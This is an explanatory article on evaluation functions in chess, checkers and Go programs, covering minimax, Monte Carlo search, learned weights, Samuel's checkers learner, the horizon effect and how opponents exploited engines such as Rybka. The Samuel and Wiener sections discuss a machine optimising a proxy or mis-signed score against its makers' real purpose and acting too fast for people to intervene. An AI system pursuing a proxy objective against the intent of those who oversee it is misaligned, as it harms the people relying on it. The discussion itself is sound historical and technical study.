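# Evaluation functions in game-playing programs and how learned evaluations are exploited

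## What an evaluation function does and how search uses it

An evaluation function assigns a game position a number that estimates how good the position is for one side. Programs that play chess, checkers or Go need one because they can look only some moves ahead, and the game is usually still undecided at the point where they stop. People wrote the first evaluation functions by hand in the late 1940s. The strongest programs now learn theirs, mostly as neural networks. Because both kinds give only estimates, a program that uses them to choose moves will sometimes head for overrated positions. An opponent who knows which positions the function misjudges can also lead the program into them on purpose.

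### Why programs stop short of the end

Shannon (1950), in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, started from the fact that in chess, a game without chance or hidden information, every position is a win for White, a draw or a win for Black if both sides play perfectly from there on. That result is the position's true value. In a few games, a short calculation gives the true value. In Nim, where players take matches from piles, a player can write the size of each pile in binary and count the ones in each column. If every count is even, the player to move loses against perfect play; otherwise that player can force a win. A machine with such a rule would only have to score the positions one move away and pick the best.

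Nobody knows a rule like that for chess. The alternative is to play out every line to its end and work backwards. Shannon assumed about 30 legal moves in a typical position, which gives roughly a thousand ways for White and Black to make one move each. With about forty such pairs of moves in a game, there are 10^120 lines of play. A machine that finished one line every microsecond would need more than 10^90 years to choose its first move. A dictionary with the right move for every position is also impractical, since Shannon put the number of positions near 10^43. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026), a textbook on game-playing programs, gives 10^47 for chess and 10^170 for Go on the full board. Checkers is a partial exception because researchers have solved it, but Chinook, the checkers program that became world champion, had exact values only for endings with eight pieces or fewer and had to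 estimate in the middle of the game like any other program.

Shannon proposed to give up the exact answer and count the things that good players count. The example in the paper scores a position P as

$$f(P) = 200\,\Delta K + 9\,\Delta Q + 5\,\Delta R + 3\,(\Delta B + \Delta N) + \Delta P - 0.5\,(\Delta D + \Delta S + \Delta I) + 0.1\,\Delta M$$

Each Δ stands for White's count minus Black's. On the right-hand side, K, Q, R, B, N and P count kings, queens, rooks, bishops, knights and pawns. D, S and I count doubled, backward and isolated pawns, all weaknesses, and M is mobility, the number of legal moves a side has. Suppose White is a pawn ahead but has one more isolated pawn than Black, and 30 legal moves against Black's 38. Then f = 1 − 0.5 − 0.8 = −0.3, slightly in Black's favour despite the extra pawn. Shannon offered the weights 0.5 and 0.1 as rough guesses. The king's weight of 200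 only ensures that checkmate outweighs everything else.

Alan Turing arrived at much the same design. He and the economist David Champernowne drew up a set of chess rules for a machine in 1948, and *The Essential Turing* (Turing, 2004), a posthumous collection, includes a later version from 1953. It values a pawn at 1, a knight at 3, a bishop at 3½, a rook at 5 and a queen at 10, and divides White's total by Black's. Turing preferred the ratio to the difference because it encourages the side that is ahead to trade pieces. A side that leads by 20 points to 15 has a ratio of 1.33. Trading queens makes the score 10 to 5 and raises the ratio to 2, though the lead is still five points. In the one game that Turing printed, these rules lost to a weak player in 29 moves. Turing called them "quite defenceless" against forks, which are attacks on two pieces at once.

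A position's true value is a win, a draw or a loss, while Shannon's score can take almost any value. Shannon thought this was appropriate because players make mistakes, and they find it easier to win with an extra queen than with an extra pawn. His score was therefore never quite an estimate of the true value, because it combines who would win under perfect play with how hard the win would be.

### Minimax, and what one wrong score does

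Minimax search looks ahead a number of moves, scores the end positions, and assumes each side picks what is best for itself. Here is a search two moves deep, with three moves for White and three replies to each. The right-hand column comes from an example of Shannon's, and the nine scores behind it are only illustrative.

| White's move | Scores after Black's three replies | Value of the move |
|---|---|---|
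| A | +1, +4, +2 | +1 |
| B | −7, +3, +5 | −7 |
| C | −6, 0, +2 | −6 |

Black wants a low score, so each row is worth its smallest number. White chooses row A, whose smallest number is the largest. A deeper search alternates these two steps, working back from the positions where it stops to the current position.

Suppose the evaluation function misjudges one of the nine positions. After move B, Black's strongest reply traps White's queen. The position is worth −7 because White will lose the queen a move later, but a plain count of the pieces still includes it and gives +2, nine points too high. The values in row B are now +2, +3 and +5. The smallest is higher than the +1 of row A, so the program plays B and ends up eight points worse off than it would have been after A.

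The effect of an error depends heavily on where it falls. Nine extra points on the +3 or the +5 in row B would have changed nothing, because Black would still have had the reply at −7. If Black had had two replies worth −7, one error could not have hidden them both. Errors in the other direction can also do harm. If the evaluation function scored the +1 in row A as −8, the program would play C.

Few programs search the whole tree. Alpha-beta search skips replies that cannot affect the result. By Plaat's formula, it can score as few as 1,999 of the million end positions in a tree with ten moves available at each position and a depth of six. It is faster than plain minimax but returns the same value, including any errors.

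The trapped queen is a typical fault, and Shannon and Turing each had a remedy for faults of this kind. Shannon's example was an exchange of queens, in which White is a queen ahead for one move and a score taken then is meaningless. Because the formula makes sense only in quiet positions ("quiescent" in Shannon's word), he added a second function, g(P). It equals 1 if a piece of lower value attacks any piece, if a piece has more attackers than defenders, or if there is a check on a square that the opponent controls. Otherwise it is 0. The search would continue until g reached 0, though never for more than about ten moves. Turing had a similar rule, under which a position is "dead", and ready for scoring, if it lies more than two moves ahead and the next move cannot be a capture, a recapture or mate.

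Programmers call this quiescence search. In the example, the piece that attacks the queen is worth less than the queen, so g is 1. The search would continue and find the capture, and move B's score would drop back to −7. Quiescence search does not help with faults that no capture or check reveals, such as a pawn formation that will lose slowly over thirty moves.

### Monte Carlo tree search

In minimax, a single extreme score can decide the choice of move. Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which spread among Go programs from 2006, averages scores instead and searches more under moves that have scored well so far, so its tree grows unevenly. Plaat describes one pass, or visit, in four steps. The program goes down the tree from the current position, using a selection formula to choose each move. It then adds a new position at the bottom, obtains a result for it, and passes that result back up,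 updating an average and a count at every position on the way.

In the first programs of this kind the result came from random or nearly random moves played to the end of the game, so they had no need of an evaluation function. AlphaZero and its successors use a value network there, a neural network that predicts the result of the game. One of these successors is the Go program KataGo, which Wu (2019) introduced in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*. At each point KataGo follows the move with the highest value of

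$$Q + c\,P\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1+n}$$

Q is the average predicted result over all positions searched so far beneath the move. P is the move's prior, the probability the network gives it before any search. N is the total number of visits to all moves from this position, and n is the number of visits to this move. The constant c sets how much the program explores. In KataGo it is 1.1, while in the version that *Monte-Carlo Graph Search for AlphaZero* (2020) describes, it starts at 2.5 and rises slowly with the number of visits.

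Suppose the search has made 100 visits, 80 to move A and 20 to move B, on a scale where 1 is a win and 0 is a loss. A has an average of 0.55 and a prior of 0.6, and B has an average of 0.50 and a prior of 0.4. For A, the formula gives 0.55 + 1.1 × 0.6 × 10/81, or about 0.63. For B, it gives 0.50 + 1.1 × 0.4 × 10/21, or about 0.71. The next visit goes to B, which has been tried less. If B's average had been 0.30, its total would have been 0.51 and the visit would have gone to A.

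When time runs out, the program usually plays the move with the most visits. It does not choose the move with the highest average because, as Plaat explains, a high average may come from only a few visits and so be unreliable. This rule and the averaging reduce the effect of any single wrong score, but they help much less when many positions share an error. If the network overrates a group of similar positions, each further visit returns another inflated score, so Q stays high and the formula keeps choosing moves that lead to those positions.

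The prior can also cause search to overlook a strong move. In the example above, a strong reply with a prior of 0.001 gets an exploration bonus of only 0.011 before its first visit. Wu observed a related problem in informal tests, where KataGo could try a good move at random, give it a poor first score, and then not search it further. During training, KataGo therefore forces a minimum number of visits to each move from the current position once that move has been visited.

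### Three ways to learn an evaluation

Shannon suggested that a second program might adjust the weights according to the results of games. The simplest way to do this is to collect positions from finished games, note who won, and adjust the weights until the scores predict the results as well as possible. KataGo's value network learns this way from self-play, or games against itself. Apart from a constant factor, the penalty for each position is −ln p, where p is the probability the network gave to the actual result. If the network gives a win a probability of 0.8, the penalty is 0.22 if the game is won and 1.61 if it is lost.

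Wu points out that a whole game supplies only one such result, and that this result is noisy. A position that was lost against best play is labeled "win" if the opponent blundered afterwards. So the network learns how often players like those in the training games win from similar positions, which matches the true value only if those players are perfect. Plaat reports that the fitted weights often differ considerably from hand-tuned ones, and that they "work, but don't make sense".

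Temporal-difference learning takes most of its corrections from within the game. It trains the evaluation function so that its score for a position agrees with its score for the positions that follow. Baxter, Tridgell and Weaver, in *TDLeaf(λ)*, give the rule for a game with positions x₁ to x_T. Write J(x, w) for the score of position x under weights w, and let the score of the final position be the actual result. The temporal difference at step t is

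$$d_t = J(x_{t+1}, w) - J(x_t, w)$$

and after the game the weights change to

$$w + \alpha \sum_{t=1}^{T-1} \nabla J(x_t, w) \sum_{j=t}^{T-1} \lambda^{\,j-t} d_j$$

The learning rate α sets the size of the step, and ∇J(x_t, w) is how much the score would change with each weight. In a weighted sum like Shannon's, that is the count the weight multiplies. λ, which is between 0 and 1, controls how strongly later changes in the score affect the correction. At λ = 0, each score moves towards the next one. For example, if the score goes from 0.4 to 0.6 in one move, the count is 2 and α is 0.1, the weight rises by 0.1 × 2 × 0.2 = 0.04. At λ = 1, the differences between successive scores add up to the final result minus the current score, so each score moves towards the result of the game.

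The last source of corrections is deeper search. *Studies in Machine Learning Using Game Playing* (Seale, 1990) describes how Arthur Samuel's checkers program used this method. The program scored a position directly, then searched ahead to get a second score. It treated the second score as the better one and adjusted the weights to bring the first closer to it.

Baxter and colleagues combined this idea with temporal-difference learning. They applied the learning rule to the positions at the end of the search's best line instead of the positions on the board. Their chess program, KnightCap, started with sensible piece values and every other weight at zero. Over 308 games on an internet chess server, its rating there rose from 1650 to about 2110.

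Learning from search can leave errors in the evaluation function uncorrected, because the deeper score comes from the same function, applied a few moves later. If the function overrates a kind of position now and still overrates it six moves later, the two scores match and the weights don't change. Temporal-difference learning with a low λ has much the same weakness, except at the end of the game, when it uses the actual result. Seale believed that Samuel's method worked because the program also had a fixed goal, winning pieces, that was separate from the weights it was adjusting.

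The games a program learns from matter too. Another copy of KnightCap learned from 600 games against itself, then lost a match to the server-trained version by 11 points to 89. Baxter and colleagues argued that this happened because a deterministic program playing itself goes through many nearly identical games, which looked very different from the games people play.

### Why the highest score tends to be too high

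Search compares many estimates and keeps the best, which creates a bias even when the evaluation function has none. Suppose ten moves are equally good, and each score has a random error with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one pawn. The highest score then belongs to the move with the largest upward error, which averages 1.54 pawns. With three moves, it would average 0.85. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) gives the general rule that the winner's score is too high by an average of σ times m_N, where σ is the standard deviation of the errors and m_N is the average of the largest of N draws from a standard normal distribution. This is called the winner's curse, after auctions in which the highest bidder has probably overestimated the prize. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, described the same effect in decision analysis, where people rank alternatives by estimated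 value.

When ten moves are equally good, the curse is harmless. The program's score is a pawn and a half too high, but the move it chooses is as good as any other. *Valuing Winners* (2026), a paper about picking the best treatment from an experiment, distinguishes the gap between the chosen option's estimate and its true worth from regret. Regret is the gap between the true worth of the best option and that of the chosen one, and it is the only one of the two that makes a program lose games.

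Regret occurs only when a worse move's score is uncertain enough to come out on top. Suppose the program correctly scores every move but one at exactly 0. The remaining move is truly worth −1, and its estimate has a standard deviation of 2. The program picks this move whenever the estimate lands above 0, which requires an upward error of more than half a standard deviation and happens about 31% of the time. In those cases the estimate averages about +1.3, although the move is still worth −1. With five such moves and independent errors, the chance that at least one estimate lands above 0 rises to 84%, even though the evaluation function is just as accurate as before.

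Errors affect the choice less when the moves' true values are further apart, and in Smith and Winkler's simulations, whose figures they corrected in 2007, the expected disappointment shrinks accordingly. A program that knew how uncertain each score was could also mark down the uncertain ones, which is why *Decision System Engineering* limits its result to evaluators that don't make this adjustment. Shannon's formula, though, gives a score with no margin of error.

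At the opponent's turn, minimax keeps the lowest score and so favours underestimates. This partly offsets the bias towards overestimates at the program's own turn, but not dependably. Plaat describes how a position's score tends to swing up and down with each extra move of search depth, because the last layer alternates between a maximum and a minimum.

Random errors are also less harmful than systematic ones. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a model that is accurate, stable and well calibrated on its data, then has an optimiser choose whatever the model rates highest. The optimiser chooses options that the model misjudges, and their true performance is zero, so none of the predicted gain is real. Good average accuracy didn't prevent this, because the optimiser had moved away from the cases that made up the average. A game search does the same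 whenever it examines positions that were rare in the training games.

### Errors that the search finds and errors that an opponent finds

The program's makers want it to win, but it optimizes the score, which is a measurable proxy for winning. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Exploiting an evaluation function means steering the game to positions that it scores wrongly, and either side can do this.

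In the example of the trapped queen, the program's own search led it to a position it had overrated. Black set no trap in advance and only had to find a good reply. This kind of failure requires a position that the program scores too highly and can reach against the replies it rates as Black's best. Because the program searches again at every move, it may detect the error as the position gets closer, while it can still choose a different line. If it doesn't, it loses points in ordinary games, where its programmers can notice the fault and training can correct it.

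An opponent can also deliberately look for these errors. Shannon foresaw a simple case, in which a machine that always plays the same move in the same position will keep losing the same game to anyone who has beaten it once. His remedy was to choose at random among moves with nearly equal scores. This stops an opponent who has memorised one line of play, but not one who understands what kind of position the machine misjudges. A player who knew that Turing's program did not account for forks, for example, could have set up one fork after another. The program does not have to rate the bad position above all others, only highly enough not to avoid it. The position may never come up in normal play, in which case neither ordinary games nor training on them will show that its score is wrong.

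## Samuel's checkers program: learning the weights of an evaluation

Shannon and Turing chose the weights of their evaluation functions themselves, but Arthur Samuel of IBM wanted a program to find its own. He had a checkers program running in 1952 and a learning version in 1955, which he showed on television in 1956. He published the method in 1959. Samuel gave the program the rules, a list of features that might matter, and one fixed measure of which side was ahead. After 8 to 10 hours of play, it was better at checkers than he was, though by his own account he was not a very good player. Sutton (1988), whose paper gave temporal-difference learning its name, called the program the earliest and best-known use of such a method.

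### How the program set its weights

The score was a weighted sum like Shannon's. Its main term was piece advantage, which compared the two sides' pieces and counted a king as one and a half ordinary pieces. Samuel wrote 38 other terms, with 16 in use at any time and 22 in reserve. Each subtracted a count for one side from the same count for the other, such as the number of squares a side could move to or the number of its kings in the centre of the board. Eleven of the terms combined two simpler ones. Such a term might equal 1 if a side was ahead in mobility but not in control of the centre, and 0 otherwise.

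The program searched at least three moves ahead, counting each side's moves separately, continued through captures, and chose its move by minimax. It learned by playing both sides, as Alpha and Beta. Alpha changed its weights after every move, while Beta kept the same weights for a whole game. If Alpha won, Beta took over Alpha's weights. If Beta won, Alpha got a black mark, and after three black marks the program set the weight of Alpha's leading term to zero. Samuel thought of learning as a climb towards the best set of weights, and he hoped this change would free a program stuck on a lower peak.

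At each turn, Alpha compared the score it had given the position one turn earlier with the score it now got by searching ahead from the current position. Samuel called the difference delta. If the old score was +4 and the search now gives +10, delta is +6, which suggests that the old score was too low. Terms that had pushed the old score up should then get more weight, and terms that had pushed it down should get less.

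Alpha did not apply these corrections to the weights directly. For each term it kept a correlation C, a running record of how often the term's contribution had the same sign as delta:

$$C_{\text{new}} = C_{\text{old}} + \frac{s - C_{\text{old}}}{N}$$

Here s is +1 if the signs agreed and −1 if they did not. N is roughly the number of times the program has used the term, but never less than 16 or more than 256. If C is 0.30 and N is 16, an agreement raises C to about 0.34 and a disagreement lowers it to about 0.22.

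The term with the highest correlation then received a fixed maximum weight, and the others received smaller powers of two. After 42 games in the second series of tests, the leading term had a correlation of 0.45 and a weight of 2^18, while a term with a correlation of 0.19 had a weight of only 2^8, about a thousandth as much. If a correlation turned negative, the term changed sign.

After each move, the active term with the lowest correlation also received a tally. When a term reached eight tallies, it moved to the bottom of the reserve list, and the term at the top replaced it. This happened about once every eight moves, so a rejected term got another trial after about 176 moves.

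### A score that serves as its own test

Samuel pointed out the difficulty in this: "the only measuring parameter available is this same scoring polynomial" that the learning is supposed to improve. He used search to get around it. The further a program looks ahead, the less the polynomial's quality matters, because the search reaches more of the captures that a position leads to, and these change the piece count.

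Seale credited the method's success to its fixed goal of winning pieces. Alpha could not change the weight or the sign of piece advantage. If the programmer reversed the sign, the program would play give-away checkers, in which each player tries to lose all their pieces. Samuel wrote that it could then only learn to play "a better and better give-away game". The learning rule would work as before. If a search found a way to lose two men, it would return a high score, delta would be positive, and the terms that had favoured the position would gain weight. Samuel therefore regarded the sign as part of the task's definition, which the experimenter has to fix.

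Without a fixed term, the learning might also have settled on a score that carries no information. Suppose the evaluation function gives every position 32, the number of playing squares on a checkerboard. Every line of the search then ends in 32, so minimax also returns 32 and delta is 0. No weight changes, and the program has no basis for choosing between moves. The scores differ only when the search reaches a win or loss, which it cannot do from most positions. In a footnote, Samuel warned that the program might keep only terms that never vary, such as a count of the squares, and added that requiring the piece advantage term prevents this.

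If piece advantage changes with every capture, the score can't stay constant unless other terms offset it. In *Applications and Case Studies*, a chapter of their textbook on reinforcement learning, Sutton and Barto object that the fixed term makes useless solutions less likely but doesn't rule them out, because the other weights could cancel it. None of the terms Samuel lists is a plain count of pieces, so exact cancellation looks unlikely in his program. Partial cancellation seems more plausible, because a side with more pieces usually has more squares to move to, and a negative weight on mobility would offset some of its lead.

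### Two series of tests

The first series ran for 28 games and began with 16 arbitrarily chosen terms of equal weight. Samuel reported it in blocks of seven games.

| Games | Alpha won | Alpha lost | Changes at the top of the list of terms | Quality of play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 3 | 4 | at least 14 | extremely poor |
| 8–14 | 6 | 1 | at least 8 | improving, still rather bad |
| 15–21 | 5 | 2 | at least 8 | "tricky but beatable" |
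| 22–28 | 2 | 5 | at least 4 | close to better than average |

Alpha won 16 games and lost 12, but this record is a poor measure of how much it had learned, because Beta kept receiving Alpha's weights. In the last block Alpha lost five games out of seven, although it was playing better than ever. The list of terms is more informative. At least 20 different terms had the largest weight at some point, and two of them returned to the top with the opposite sign. Samuel concluded that the program did learn, and surprisingly fast, but that the learning was "quite erratic".

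Samuel had already removed two causes of instability. Early versions of the program compared the new score with an old one computed before the latest change of weights. Delta therefore partly measured the change of weights, and the weights swung back and forth like an electrical circuit with a long delay in its feedback loop. Samuel fixed this by rescoring the old position with the new weights. New terms caused the other problem, because a term's correlation after a single use would be +1 or −1. He had the program treat each new term as if it had already been used 16 times with a correlation of zero.

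The first series exposed more faults. Bad play by the opponent often led the program to correct its weights wrongly. If the opponent blundered away a man, Alpha's score jumped and delta was positive, so Alpha credited whatever terms had favoured the position before the blunder. A fall in the score cannot come from an opponent's mistake, so in Samuel's revised version Alpha still corrected every contributing term when delta was negative. When delta was positive, it corrected only the terms whose contributions had the opposite sign to the overall score. If that score was positive, for example, it left the positive terms alone.

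New terms were still reaching the top of the list on too little evidence, so Samuel cut the rate of replacement to one every 32 moves. The program also ignored small deltas, so it gave credit to the position just before a spectacular capture and none to the quiet moves that had prepared it. Samuel revised it to keep comparing later scores with the score of the same early position until the difference was large enough to count. This could give credit to a position too far back, and he partly compensated by scoring the early position with a short search. He also changed the rule for Beta so that it adopted Alpha's weights only after Alpha had won a majority of games, because a single win might be luck, or Alpha's weights might have deteriorated after it gained an early advantage.

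In the first 28 games of the second series, Alpha won 18, lost 4 and drew 6. Part of this apparent improvement arose because Alpha was often playing an outdated opponent. Beta adopted Alpha's weights less often, both by design and because a programming error blocked the adoption for some of the time. The weights are better evidence of improvement. After 13 or 14 games, it was clear that many terms had started with the wrong sign, and after 31 or 32 games the weights began to settle.

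After 28 games the program still could not win with two kings against one in a double corner. Samuel had seen why such endings are difficult in a separate program, which memorised positions and their scores. Two kings beat one from almost any position, so moves that make progress score no better than moves that don't. Samuel addressed this by reducing a score slightly for each move it was passed back through the search, so that a quick win scored higher than a slow one.

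It is less clear whether long self-play made the program worse. Sutton and Barto write that Samuel observed this, and they suggest that setting the leading weight to zero may have helped by moving the program away from evaluations that were consistent but had little to do with winning. The evidence in the 1959 paper is weaker, since it describes bad spells but no long decline. Samuel expected that Alpha, once near a peak, might lose more than half its games for a while, because any small change would make it worse, and he saw some signs of this. But he also reported that 20 further games, played after the first 42 of the second series, confirmed that the weights were settling. He thought he had too few games to show that the procedure was stable.

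### Learning from masters' moves

In 1967 Samuel largely got rid of the circularity by bringing in a standard from outside the program. Samuel, in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II*, describes a library of about 250,000 positions from games between masters. At each position the program compared the master's move with the other legal moves. For each term, it counted the alternatives that gave the term a lower value than the master's move did (L) and those that gave it a higher value (H). The term's weight was then

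$$C = \frac{L - H}{L + H}$$

with L and H added up over all the positions. If a single position has six alternatives with a lower value and two with a higher one, it gives 4/8, or 0.5. The method assumes that the master's move is the only good one. Samuel knew that this was often false, but he expected the errors to average out over enough moves.

He also tried signature tables as an alternative to a weighted sum, which cannot easily represent features that matter only in combination. In one version, he sorted 27 features into nine groups of three and gave each feature only three, five or seven possible values. Every combination of values within a group had its own entry in a table, and two further layers of tables merged the results into a score. The tables did much better than the sum on masters' moves. On a scale where 1 means the program always rated the master's move above every alternative,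 the tables reached 0.48 after about 173,000 moves, while the sum stopped improving at 0.26 after about 50,000. Hans Berliner, who wrote chess and backgammon programs, later criticised Samuel's nonlinear terms.

Samuel also found that many poor terms with small weights could add up in the weighted sum and override a good one. With 15 terms, the program drew five games and lost one against R. W. Nealey, the US blind checkers champion. A checkers analyst picked out its six worst moves, and Samuel had the program choose again in those positions. With 20 terms it did no better, but with only 10 it clearly improved on two of the six. Samuel noted that the shorter list might have led to worse mistakes elsewhere.

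Even after 100,000 positions from masters' games, some entries in the tables were empty because their combinations of features had never come up. Samuel first thought that such combinations would be rare in play too. But a search examines many positions that no master would reach, and some of these led to entries with little or no data behind them. He thought this was probably why the program played somewhat erratically until it had learned from a fairly large number of moves. As a stopgap, he estimated the empty entries from related ones.

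The program was still no match for the best players. In 1965 the world champion, W. F. Hellman, won all four of their games by mail and drew one hurried game over the board. Samuel noticed that the masters who beat the program had all asked searching questions about it, while good players who failed to win were usually in awe of it and made little attempt to understand it. These impressions come from a handful of games, and stronger players may simply be more curious. But the impressions fit the idea that knowing how a program evaluates positions helps an opponent.

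### Wiener's warning and Samuel's reply

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, pointed out that machines like the IBM program could beat their programmer after 10 to 20 hours of learning, using tactics the programmer had not foreseen. To Wiener, this meant that they had escaped their maker's complete control. He also noticed that they were clumsy at finishing a game because they used one strategy throughout, although the value of pieces matters less when the board is nearly empty and the main problem is to get into position. By 1967, Samuel was using separate weights for six phases of the game.

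Wiener worried most about war. A machine that decides when to launch missiles cannot learn from real nuclear wars, so it would have to learn from war games, which need rules for who wins. If those rules differ from what a country wants, Wiener argued, the machine might win "a nominal victory on points" while sacrificing everything the country cares about, including its survival. It might also act too fast for anyone to step in. He concluded that people should be sure beforehand that the purpose they put into a machine is "the purpose which we really desire".

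Samuel replied in the journal *Science* that September. "A machine is not a genie," he wrote, in a passage quoted in Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel*. He argued that a machine has no will and that, apart from the occasional malfunction, it puts out only what someone put in. Any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or follow from them by rules the programmer set.

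This answers the fear of a machine with a will of its own, but Wiener's argument about points does not depend on the machine having one. In Samuel's own example, a checkers program with the wrong sign on piece advantage does exactly what its programmer specified, and learning makes it more effective at losing. The mistake does little harm in checkers, because the programmer can watch a game and correct the sign. Wiener was worried about a machine whose first real use would be in a war, where such a mistake could do great harm before anyone corrected it.

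Samuel did not change his mind. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Samuel (1962) called the field "neither a myth nor a threat to man", and Samuel (1981) still accused Wiener of "an almost paranoid obsession with the dangers of automation". Yet in the same 1981 comments he agreed with Wiener's statement from the early 1950s that the danger from machines lies in their being "a material embodiment of our own stupidities and shortcomings".

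## Berliner's chess and backgammon programs: how search uses faults in a hand-built evaluation

Hans Berliner won the world correspondence chess championship in 1968 and then wrote chess and backgammon programs at Carnegie Mellon University. Like Shannon, he built his evaluation functions by hand. He studied how flaws in the function or the search lead a program to make bad choices, and he named three such failures. The horizon effect comes from where a search stops. The blemish effect and the suicide construction come from how an evaluation function combines its terms.

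### The horizon effect

Berliner (1973), in *Some Necessary Conditions for a Master Chess Program*, named the "horizon effect", a fault of programs that cannot search to the end of the game. Such a program can delay a loss by making threats that the opponent has to answer. Each threat uses two half-moves of the search, one for each side, so after one or two threats the loss comes later than the last position the program scores and no longer affects its choice of move.

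Berliner (1974), in *Chess as Problem Solving*, his doctoral thesis, works through an example with White to play. A black pawn on b5 attacks White's bishop on a4. The bishop can retreat to b3, but then another black pawn advances from c5 to c4 and attacks it again, and this time it has nowhere to go. White cannot save the bishop. The program searches three half-moves and then runs a quiescence search that follows only captures. These are the lines that matter (Bb3 means that the bishop moves to b3, an x marks a capture, and pawn moves have no capital letter):

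| White | Black | White | Position when the search stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bb3 | c4 | any move | Black can capture the bishop |
| e5 | bxa4 | exf6 | Black has won a bishop and White a knight |
| e5 | dxe5 | Bb3 | White is a pawn down, and no capture wins the bishop |

White's pawn move to e5 attacks a knight, so Black does better to take the pawn than the bishop. The program scores e5 as losing a pawn and Bb3 as losing a bishop, so it plays e5. But Black can still play c4 after the last line in the table. This move would be the fourth half-move, and the quiescence search leaves it out because it captures nothing.

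On the next move, the program searches again and finds the same threat. Now it gives up a rook for Black's bishop on d7, a knight recaptures, and White's bishop retreats to b3 on the third half-move. By Shannon's values this trade loses two points, while the bishop is worth three. Then Black plays c4 and wins the bishop anyway, so White has lost a pawn and the difference between a rook and a bishop for nothing. Berliner had watched programs do this for five or six moves in a row, turning a comfortable lead into a hopeless position.

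He also described a positive form, in which a program pursues a gain that it can't keep. In one position White wants a knight on e5, but Black can drive it away at once by advancing a pawn. The program searches five half-moves. If it first trades a pawn and a rook, the trades take up four half-moves and the knight reaches e5 on the fifth, so the search ends before Black's pawn advance. The evaluation function gives full credit for the well-placed knight, so the program makes the pawn trade, which it can't undo, to reach a square that the knight will have to leave.

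### What quiescence search and extensions cure

Quiescence search, which catches losses that captures reveal, fails in the bishop example because the decisive move is a quiet pawn advance. Shannon's wider test, which also looked for pieces under attack, would miss the threat too, because nothing attacks the bishop on b3 until the pawn reaches c4.

Richard Greenblatt's 1967 program, the first to attract wide attention in human tournaments, searched two half-moves further along each new best line it found. In the example, this extended search reaches c4 and shows that the line beginning with e5 loses the bishop as well, so the program no longer has a reason to give up the pawn. Berliner pointed out that two extra half-moves reveal only threats that take one move to carry out, so the search still misses threats that take two. He thought programmers seldom noticed this because the programs of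 the time made so many simpler mistakes.

A deeper search also helps because the program has to give up material for each delay. To hide the loss of the bishop from a search of five half-moves, White would have to make both sacrifices. Together they lose three points, as much as the bishop is worth, so the delay no longer looks better than losing the bishop. Delaying can still look better when the piece under threat is a queen and the sacrifices are pawns.

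Berliner responded by dropping the division between a main search and a quiescence search and applying the same rules throughout. His program CAPS-II did this and regularly searched ten half-moves ahead, while the best programs of the day searched about five. However, it accounted only for material won and lost, and by Berliner's account it did not play very good chess. In a 1992 encyclopedia article quoted on the Chessprogramming wiki, the computer scientist Tony Marsland still called the horizon effect an unresolved defect.

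Faster machines have since removed the simple cases. Friedel (2020), in *Darkness on the Horizon (1)*, an updated version of a 1983 magazine article, gives a position in which Black wins easily by accepting the loss of a rook. Many programs of the early 1980s instead pushed four pawns in a row into the path of White's bishop to delay losing the rook, and only drew. Friedel wanted to let readers play against a program that made this mistake, but a modern engine won even when limited to a thousandth of a second per move.

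### Opponents who used the fault

In these examples the program goes wrong on its own. Friedel also showed how a person could cause the fault, using a commercial chess computer, the CC Sensory 9, on one of its lower levels. White has a king and a bishop, and the king can take a black knight in the corner. Taking it loses, because Black's king comes to the centre and Black's pawns win the game. So Friedel moved the white king one square away from the knight.

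The computer could have won by bringing its king to the centre at once. But its search found that White's king would then go back and win the knight, so it pushed a pawn that the bishop had to take. This delayed the loss of the knight beyond its search depth. Two moves later it gave up a second pawn for the same reason, and the game was a draw. Friedel explains that if White's king had stayed next to the knight, the computer would have found that the knight was lost in any case and would have gone on to win.

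The chess engine Rybka was far stronger, but in 2007 an opponent's operator set up a similar mistake. It arose from the fifty-move rule, under which a game is drawn if each side makes fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move. That September, Rybka played a ten-game match against another engine, Zappa, in Mexico City. In the fourth game, Rybka was ahead on material by its own count, but Zappa's pieces formed a fortress, a defensive arrangement that the other side can't break into. Around move 100, Rybka's operator offered a draw.

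Zappa's operator, Erdogan Günes, refused a draw although Zappa had no winning chances. The chess journalist Peter Doggers, who was standing next to the board, asked him why. Doggers reports in *What a way to win* that the Zappa team expected Rybka to give up a pawn as a draw under the fifty-move rule approached. Rybka scored the position above zero and a draw at exactly zero. If its score was +1.5, giving up a pawn would still leave it at about +0.5, which is better than 0.

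The game score in the Chessprogramming wiki's *Zappa versus Rybka 2007* supports this. Neither side had captured anything or moved a pawn since move 60, and on move 109 Rybka pushed a pawn to a square where a rook could take it. Rybka later lost two more pawns, and Zappa checkmated it on move 180. Zappa won the match 5½ to 4½, so a draw in this game would have tied the match.

As in the bishop sacrifices, Rybka gave up material to delay a result it could not avoid. A deeper search would have helped only if it had reached the eventual loss, dozens of moves later. The underlying error was in the evaluation function, which counted an advantage that Rybka could not use. If the function had scored the fortress as zero, the pawn sacrifice would have scored worse than the draw.

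Hikaru Nakamura, an American grandmaster, beat Rybka by the same means in 2008, in a game with three minutes per side. Copeland's *Hikaru Nakamura Crushes Computer In Blitz Chess* describes how Nakamura let the engine advance its pawns until they blocked the whole board. He twice offered a rook for a less valuable piece. Rybka accepted and its score rose, though rooks are worth little without open lines. As a fifty-move draw approached, Rybka opened the position with a pawn move, which Copeland calls a serious error. Nakamura broke through, promoted most of his pawns to bishops and gave checkmate on move 271. Copeland watched many such games online and recalls that masters found these plans by trial and error, because the engine repeated its mistakes from game to game.

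Chess engines could badly misjudge blocked positions. Mackenzie (2008), in *More on computers and humans*, recounts a 2004 game against Fritz 7, which was well ahead on material but let the pawns lock together. Twice it moved a pawn just before the fifty-move rule would have allowed a draw, and it accepted a draw on move 192. A later version, Fritz 9, examined a position from this game for fifteen minutes and still put White 2.6 pawns ahead, although White could not break through. Mackenzie considered adding a rule to detect blockades, but noted that somebody would have to decide when it should switch on in positions that are almost blocked. Berliner had shown in the 1970s that this kind of switch causes its own problems.

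### The blemish effect

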